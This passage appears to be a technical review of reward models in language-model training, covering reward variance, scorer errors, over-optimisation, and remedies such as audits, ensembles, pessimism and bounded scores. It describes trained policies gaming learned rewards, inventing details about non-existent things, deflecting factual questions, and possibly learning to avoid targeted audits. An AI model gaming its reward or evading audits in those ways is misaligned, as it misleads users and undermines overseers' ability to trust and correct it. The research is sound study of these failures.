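With the current scores, the rate is 0.11 for A and −0.26 for D. If all the scores are close to the average, every rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

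Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. This holds for increases in the true reward as well as the learned one. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and also changes slowly, so it can't grow quickly during training.

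A developer could easily fix scores that are uniformly too small by multiplying them, but uneven gaps are a more serious problem. A scorer may put fluent text far above gibberish while giving nearly equal scores to all the fluent outputs that the policy produces. Razin and colleagues prove that training with even a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow for this reason, while training with a scorer that misorders almost every pair can be fast if it puts a single good output far above the rest. This proof assumes a simple policy with one logit per output.

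They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, stood in for the true reward. They trained five scorers on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate scorer with low variance by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its order. After they had normalised all the scores to a common scale, the results were:

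| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

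Training with the perfectly accurate scorer, which had small gaps between its scores, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate scorers. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the learned scorers raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned scorers and sometimes fell.

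After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only a few scorers, and the researchers had designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

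A second experiment used four public reward models to train several language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much. High variance helps a policy improve its score quickly, but the reward model must also be accurate enough for the true reward to improve with it.

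These results may help explain why Chittepu and colleagues' most accurate method didn't produce the best policy, although the theory doesn't apply directly to DPO, which has no separate scorer.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies mistakes by their effect on training, starting from the same formula for how fast a logit changes. An output's logit rises fastest when the output is already fairly likely and scores well above average, so a common, mediocre output can rise faster than a rare, excellent one.

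Suppose a policy writes A 1% of the time, B 30% and D 69%, and that the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.8 for B and −1 for D. The average reward is −0.44. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, and B's at 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37, which is about 26 times as fast. If B comes to make up 99% of the outputs, with A and D sharing the rest equally, the average reward is 0.79 and A's rate is only 0.001, so the policy keeps writing summaries without the date.

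Now suppose the scorer wrongly gives B a score of −1. The average score is then −0.98, and A is the only summary whose logit rises. The error is beneficial because it stops the policy from settling on B. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. Errors on outputs that the policy rarely writes are usually benign, and so are errors that leave an output's score below the policy's initial average, unless it is the best output.

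An error that puts a bad output above the best one is harmful because the policy may learn to exploit the error. A smaller overestimate can also do harm. If the scorer gave D 0.8 instead of −1, D would still rank below A, but the policy could get stuck on D, as it could on B.

The proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. They also depend on how similar the outputs are. The proof about time saved assumes that the outputs are unrelated. If training on B also makes A more likely, as it might when the two summaries differ only in the date, B may not be an obstacle.

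An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested the mechanism more realistically. Each prompt included two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, the model trained with half points sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In other cases, the half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

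Shang and colleagues also used their classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong order as an error if every worse output scores below the policy's average. In the running example, C wrongly scores above B, at 1.9 to 1.8. This counts as an error if the policy's average is 1.55, but it wouldn't if the average were 2.5.

They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, ran every combination three times and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so even the highest of these correlations could be due to chance. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was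 likely to generate didn't consistently help.

Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted the gain in true reward much less well than accuracy on examples from the prompts used to train the policy. Shang and colleagues also suspect there is a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can predict this gain, because a ranking can't show whether a misplaced output is nearly as good as the best one or far worse.

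## What happens when the learned score is maximised

An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour high scores whatever their cause, so they select for scoring errors as well as quality. The learned score (the proxy reward) then usually rises by more than the quality it stands for (the true reward).

As optimisation raises the learned score, the true reward may keep rising by less than the score implies, level off, or decline. Papers often use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" for both a plateau and a decline, although further optimisation makes the outputs worse on average only during a decline, when stopping earlier would have given the developer a better model.

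### Selecting on error

Suppose each output's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of eight draws from that distribution averages 1.42. The score has a variance of 2, and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41, so best-of-8 raises the average score by 1.42 × 1.41, or 2.01. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of this increase. On average, the chosen output's quality is 1.01 above the mean, and its score overstates that quality by 1.01.

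The learned score's errors average zero over all outputs, but not over the outputs selected for their high scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. The rise in quality is the rise in score multiplied by

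variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

For best-of-8, with the standard deviation of quality still at 1, this gives:

| Standard deviation of error | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 |

A noisier scorer produces a larger rise in score but a smaller rise in quality. A developer who chose among these four scorers by how much each one's score rose would therefore pick the one that improved quality least.

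The fraction in the formula doesn't depend on n, so independent normal error produces neither a plateau nor a decline in quality. With equal variances, best-of-1,000 raises the score by 4.58 and the quality by 2.29. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every output does no harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3. If quality is still standard normal, the average quality of outputs with a given score is:

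| Score | Normal error with variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, quality declines once the score passes about 3, and an output that scores 20 is hardly better than one chosen at random. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 24 times as rare as an error of 9, so an output that scores 10 probably owes part of its score to real quality. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times as rare as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is more likely to come from a large error alone. Best-of-n can also reach such scores, since about one output in 900 scores above 10, compared with one in 3.5 million under normal error.

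Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a score whose error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. They prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as a score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it returns to the average of all outputs. Selecting for high scores then gains nothing, although it doesn't leave the policy worse than it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law, and finds that score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

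A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that produces outputs scoring above a threshold h with probability c/h and otherwise behaves as before, which raises the average score by at least about c. With the t distribution above, c equal to 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and the KL divergence is about 0.15. Raising the threshold to 100,000 cuts the divergence to about 0.002, and the average score still rises by at least 10. With normal error, the same rise would need a divergence of 12.5. Since outputs with such scores have almost no extra quality, the policy gets a very high score within a strict KL limit without improving.

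Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Light tails alone are not enough. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal, outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the scorer makes no errors on other outputs. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large errors. As the score rises, the average quality of these outputs approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the best of them need the smallest errors to reach a given score. With either limit, the true reward stops improving, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

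To find out whether reward errors have light or heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random sequences of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tails of the scores are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors.

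*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. In one of its examples, the size of the error depends on the quality. Quality then declines towards zero among the highest scores, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. So a light tail alone doesn't show that a scorer is safe to optimise.

For best-of-n, what matters in the long run is the quality of the outputs at the very top of the scorer's range. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output, and q(u) the average quality at that point. Best-of-n then has an average quality of

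∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

and as n grows, nearly all the weight moves towards u = 1. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible paths for the true reward: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate fall. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. That is too strong, because q(u) = u − 1.5u^10 + u^100, plus a constant to keep it positive, makes the average quality rise, fall and rise again. But with a smoother relation between score and quality, one of the four paths is likely.

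### Outputs unlike those that were ranked

The calculations so far keep the scorer's errors fixed and only select among them. Training also moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the ranked data, where the scorer may consistently err in one direction.

Suppose all the ranked summaries of newspaper articles were 20 to 60 words long, and the longer ones were usually better because they included the reason and the date. A scorer could fit these rankings well by rewarding length. Best-of-n on similar summaries would then pick good ones. But reinforcement learning could produce 300-word summaries, which the scorer would rate even higher although no reader wants them. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

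Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a scorer can have a very low average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true reward falls far short of the best possible. This can happen when some bad policy produces only outputs that make up a small enough share of the data.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a scorer is exactly right except about one type of output. This type makes up 0.1% of the data and has a true reward of 0, but the scorer gives it 1.1. The average error is only 0.0011, and the ranking accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.8%. Yet the policy with the highest average score produces only this type, so its regret is as large as possible.

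Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data cover every possible output, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But the smaller the least common outputs' share of the data, the lower the error must be, and for a language model, most possible outputs have a share of practically zero.

They show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, although a penalty can help in particular cases. With the usual KL penalty, an output that starts with a probability of 0.1% needs a score 6.9β above the others to become as likely as all of them together. If β is 0.1, the required lead is 0.69. The overrated type above leads the best outputs by only 0.1, so it would stay rare.

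Best-of-n has its own guarantees because it can only return outputs that the starting policy produces. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds its regret in terms of n, the scorer's average error on the starting policy's outputs, and coverage, which measures how well those outputs represent the target policy's. With a suitable n, the best achievable bound is proportional to the error raised to the power 2/3, so reducing the error to an eighth makes the bound only four times tighter.

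### The scaling curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully across many scorers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and kept a tenth for testing. They then trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy against each one, and recorded the gold model's scores.

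As KL divergence grew, the true reward first rose and then declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to each scorer, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the two methods.

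Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The curve then predicted new results with n up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

Larger scorers had smaller values of β, so the true reward peaked higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, scorers of every size remained close to chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't increase the true reward at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

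Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the decline, because it would let the true reward keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the training data, and Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depended on quality. The experiment could measure only disagreement between a scorer and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want. A similar gap appeared when readers judged BRIO's summaries.

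### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived such a rule from a simple model of the problem.

In the model there is a large pool of possible outputs. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of future prompts. The starting policy has no information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The new policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its gain in true reward can't then exceed

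σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain has two ceilings, one set by K and one by the data, and the lower of the two applies.

The proof of the first ceiling uses an inequality that holds for any function f. The average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), as for any normal distribution. This gives

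t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and dividing by t gives an upper limit of K/t + tσ²/2 on the gain. The limit is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the second ceiling, M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a new prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other output, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the amount by which the highest reward among the suitable compared outputs exceeds μ, or zero if none exceeds it. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over the suitable compared outputs, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential function curves upwards, so e raised to the average of tZ can't exceed the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same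 choice of t finishes the proof.

Increasing pM from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the data ceiling only from 3.9σ to 4.9σ. A policy would need a KL divergence of at least 7.6 to reach 3.9σ and at least 12.2 to reach 4.9σ. With best-of-n sampling, these divergences correspond to about 5,400 and 540,000 candidates.

Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a scorer that come within a constant factor of the bound. For large K and M, the factor is at most about √2, whether the labels are noiseless or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

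The proof does not depend on how the developer trained the scorer. Within the model, no choice of hinge, logistic or listwise loss, or of margin, can raise the ceiling. Even exact grades for every compared output would not raise it, because the second step limits only how many outputs the developer has had judged. The choice of loss still matters, because a bad loss can leave a policy far below the ceiling.

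The bound also describes true reward levelling off, not falling. In the construction, each output's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so maximising the score with a looser limit on KL divergence can't lower the true reward. True reward can fall only if the scores are worse estimates than these, given the same comparisons.

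Several of the model's assumptions may fail for real scorers:

- Independent rewards mean that comparing two outputs teaches nothing about a third. A real scorer that learns to penalise missing dates can apply this to summaries that nobody compared, so the number of judged outputs may not be the true limit.
- A reward model built from a language model already has some information about quality before it sees any comparisons, whereas in the model all information comes from the labels.
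- The pairs must be fixed in advance. Developers who collect new comparisons as the policy improves choose pairs partly on the basis of earlier results.
- A distribution of quality with a heavier upper tail than the normal would allow larger gains. The researchers checked the gold scores on four prompts, and all four distributions leaned the other way, with longer tails of poor outputs.

If the first two fail, a loss that helps a scorer generalise from the same comparisons could raise the achievable reward.

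Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, served as the true reward and labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, using the ordinary logistic loss. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average true reward each scorer reached at any n.

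For the smallest scorer with noiseless labels, these peaks fitted four formulas of the form a + b × f(M) as follows, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The predicted formula had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across all ten combinations of scorer size, label noise and selection method. In the combinations with label noise, random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

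The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which are almost linearly related over this range. For the smallest scorer, the difference in fit was not significant, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger scorers with noiseless labels, the predicted formula fitted significantly better.

The fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation behind it. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the scorers succeeded by generalising to outputs that nobody had compared, which the model represents only through p. Because the researchers took the peak for each scorer, the fits don't describe how far the true reward falls afterwards. The researchers used no human judgements, and instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, they reweighted existing responses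 to imitate its ideal result.

### Higher scores without better outputs

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) trained policies against learned scorers and found a plateau. They use the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that is not matched by true reward. The policies came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the scorers were of similar size and came from both families. The scorers all had a ranking accuracy of 79.8%. The researchers used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward and measured all rewards in standard deviations.

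After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in true reward. Some gap is normal on this measure. In the earlier best-of-8 example with equal variances, the score rises by 1.42 of its standard deviations and quality by 1.01 of its own, so 29% of the rise in score has no matching rise in quality.

The true reward levelled off without collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Across the whole study, the true reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. It also did not rise and then fall under best-of-n sampling with up to 256 candidates. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the plateau, and in a trial run with a weaker penalty the true reward fell slightly, by 0.07. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding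 that a penalty works like early stopping, since the true reward plateaus instead of declining if the policy stops changing near the peak.

A flat average can hide serious changes. Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions, and another 300 about laws, novels, towns and other things that don't exist:

| Policy | Scorer | Unbacked share | Questions answered correctly | Questions left unanswered | Details invented about non-existent things |
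|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither scorer could check facts. The Qwen scorer gave higher scores to confident details, so its policies invented them. The Llama scorer rewarded signs of diligence, so its policies explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Correct answers became less common in all four cases and almost disappeared with the Llama policy and scorer. The average true reward over ordinary prompts held steady despite this decline on factual questions.

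Training scorers on more pairs reduced the unbacked share with best-of-64 from 42% at 5,000 pairs to 25% at 20,000 and 17% at 80,000.

Larger declines in the average also still occur. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which true reward on a different test set peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while proxy reward rose to 72%. On science questions, true reward fell 22 percentage points from its peak. The proxy in these runs scored outputs against written criteria and didn't learn from rankings, so the size of the decline may be different for scorers trained on rankings.

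### Auditing the policy during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether auditing a random share of outputs during training could limit the unbacked reward. An audited output received its true reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They made the size of the fine inversely proportional to the audit rate.

The main measure was how often two independent language models preferred the final policy's responses to those of the policy before reinforcement learning. All the runs used the Qwen policy and scorer:

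| Type of audit | Share of outputs audited | Size of fine | Win rate | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| True reward for every output | 100% | – | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare ones with large fines. Auditing 20% of outputs closed about half the gap between no audits and training on the true reward throughout, while auditing 2% closed less than a tenth. Large fines probably made training unstable, because a few fined outputs could dominate an update. The rare audits still halved the unbacked share, but audits bring the true reward into training, so that measure partly reflects what the policy was trained to improve.

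The fines seem to have helped, in addition to the extra information. When the researchers audited 5% of outputs and replaced those outputs' rewards without imposing fines, the win rate was 68.0%, compared with 70.9% with fines.

Targeted audits checked outputs that the Qwen scorer rated much higher than the Llama scorer did. They produced the best result of any partial audit, but their advantage over random audits at 5% was within the margin of error. The share of outputs audited also rose from the intended 5% to 8%, because the two scorers disagreed more often as the policy changed. The gain in win rate per audit was about the same for targeted and random audits. Slightly more outputs than expected, about 3.6%, fell just below the threshold for a targeted audit. The policy may have been learning to avoid audits, but chance could also explain a difference of this size.

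Two less resource-intensive measures did worse than using no audits. Penalising length gave a win rate of 60.4%, and using the lower of two scorers' ratings gave 61.4%. Auditing requires a source of true reward that a developer can consult thousands of times during training. In this study that source was a pair of larger reward models, and auditing 5% of the outputs took about 15,000 checks per run.

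## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Besides auditing outputs, a developer can change the reward model or how training uses its scores. Each remedy addresses one cause of over-optimisation and does little about the others.

### Ensembles

If one scorer overrates an output by accident, another scorer trained on the same rankings may not. An ensemble combines scores from several scorers, for example by taking their mean or minimum.

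How much this helps depends on how independent the scorers' errors are. In the earlier best-of-8 example, where quality and error had equal variances, a single scorer raised quality by 1.01. Averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises quality by 1.30, out of a possible 1.42. If the scorers share half of their error variance, five of them raise quality by only 1.13, and even an unlimited number can't raise it by more than 1.16.

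The scorers' arbitrary constants can also change which candidate an ensemble prefers. Suppose one scorer gives summary A a 2 and wrongly gives D, which names the wrong bridge, a 3. Another scorer gives A a 2 and D a 0. The minimum is 2 for A and 0 for D, so the ensemble correctly prefers A. Adding 10 to all of the second scorer's scores wouldn't change how well it fits its training comparisons, but the minimum would then be 2 for A and 3 for D, and the ensemble would prefer D. The median has a similar problem, but the mean doesn't, because the constants shift every candidate's mean by the same amount.

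Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small multiple of (s_better + s_worse)² to the logistic loss. This term is lowest when the two scores in a pair add up to zero, so it gives all the scorers roughly the same zero point for each prompt.

They then tested where scorers' errors come from. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five scorers from each copy. For a given task and size, all 25 scorers were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two scorers from different copies each chose the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time. When one scorer overrated an output, others from the same copy tended to overrate it too, while scorers from other copies rated it much lower.

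Ensembles from different copies therefore worked better. With the largest scorers, best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with five scorers from one copy and 90% with five from different copies. The judge was a larger scorer trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their faults. But ensembles also did better than single scorers when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences.

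Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse, as in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members make. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' preference datasets, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of responses did. On the Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a useful warning on outputs similar to the training data, but on very different outputs the members may all be wrong in the same direction.

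Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper ensembles, in which the scorers share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. Adapters limited reward hacking better than separate output layers. Another method averages the parameters of several scorers into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on adapters and parameter averaging has used scorers built from a single pretrained model, which leaves the problem of shared errors unsolved.

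### Pessimism

An output may receive a high score because of a single misleading comparison. Pessimistic methods subtract from each score an uncertainty term that is larger when the comparisons provide less evidence about that output.

Zhu and colleagues' example with four outputs can be adapted to the bridge article. Suppose that naming the wrong bridge lowers a summary's true reward by 1, and including the date raises it by 0.1. Readers compare two summaries that name the wrong bridge, one with the date and one without, 10,000 times. They compare a summary that names the wrong bridge with one that names the right bridge only once, and neither of these includes the date.

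Under the Bradley–Terry model, this single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the wrong bridge. If it does, maximum likelihood estimation assigns a higher reward to naming the wrong bridge. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the estimates, which caps the estimated advantage here at about 1.4.

Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If it is 3 for the effect of the wrong bridge, it is therefore 0.03 for the effect of the date. Measured against the summary with the right bridge and no date, the scores are:

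| Summary | True reward | Plain estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bridge, date | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Right bridge, no date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong bridge, date | −0.90 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| Wrong bridge, no date | −1.00 | 1.36 | −1.64 |

A policy that maximises the plain estimate writes a summary that names the wrong bridge, while one that maximises the pessimistic estimate writes the best summary. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first policy loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons about the date there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues, with 10 to 500 comparisons, showed the same pattern.

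The uncertainty has to apply to the difference between an output's score and a reference's score, as in the table, because comparisons don't determine the constant added to all the scores. Otherwise, uncertainty about that constant could outweigh the rest, even though the constant doesn't affect which output is best.

Zhu and colleagues' calculation also requires known, fixed features, such as whether a summary includes the date. A neural network learns its own features, so their algorithm may not work directly with one. They suggest that a KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy close to outputs that the data cover. But as Eisenstein and colleagues note, the ranked outputs usually come from other models, and in that case staying close to the starting policy doesn't mean staying close to the data.

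*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies pessimism to choosing among candidates from a fixed policy. Its algorithm multiplies each output's starting probability by

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

where r is the score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To approximate these probabilities, the algorithm draws a batch of candidates, estimates λ from their scores, and goes through them in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

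Under the pessimistic formula, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose a bad output has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and wrongly scores 10, while all other outputs score 0. With β at 1, the KL penalty gives the bad output a probability of 69%, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. The pessimistic formula gives it a probability of 0.1%. The formula limits the effect of high scores on all rare outputs, without measuring how uncertain each score is, so it would also give a low probability to a rare output that really was excellent.

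For any fixed β, the algorithm's expected true reward never falls below a guaranteed level, however many candidates it draws, whereas best-of-n has no such guarantee. With a well-chosen β, the guarantee also tightens in proportion as the scorer's error falls, so cutting the error to an eighth makes it eight times tighter, compared with four times for best-of-n.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, the pessimistic algorithm's advantage over best-of-n depended on the scorer. On school maths problems with up to 8,192 candidates and a weak scorer, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and scorers were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the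 pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune n. The best β depends on the scorer's error, which a developer does not know when choosing β.

### Bounding the score

When scores have no upper limit, a few outputs with enormous scores can dominate training. Developers can prevent this by replacing the score s with

σ(s − s_ref)

where s_ref is the score of a reference output for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a reader prefers the output to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting s_ref removes the scorer's constant for that prompt. Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Preference as Reward. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues had proposed using the logarithm of the same probability, which has an upper limit but no lower one, so very bad outputs still incur large penalties.

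Bounding scores works well against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, 1% of the policy's outputs scored above 1,000, which raised its average score by at least 10. With scores between 0 and 1, the same change would raise the average by at most 0.01.

It also undoes part of the effect of a large margin. Suppose training with a hinge loss has made candidate A lead candidate B by exactly the margin. The difference between their bounded scores depends on the reference:

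| Reference | Margin | Bounded score of A | Bounded score of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Level with B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One margin below B | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| One margin below B | 3 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |

If the reference scores the same as B, tripling the margin only about doubles the difference in reward. If the reference scores lower than both candidates, tripling the margin makes the difference smaller, because both scores are now on the flat part of the curve. Small differences slow reinforcement learning, so a weak reference can leave a policy with little to learn from once its outputs are better than the reference. GRPO partly reverses the effect by normalising the scores.

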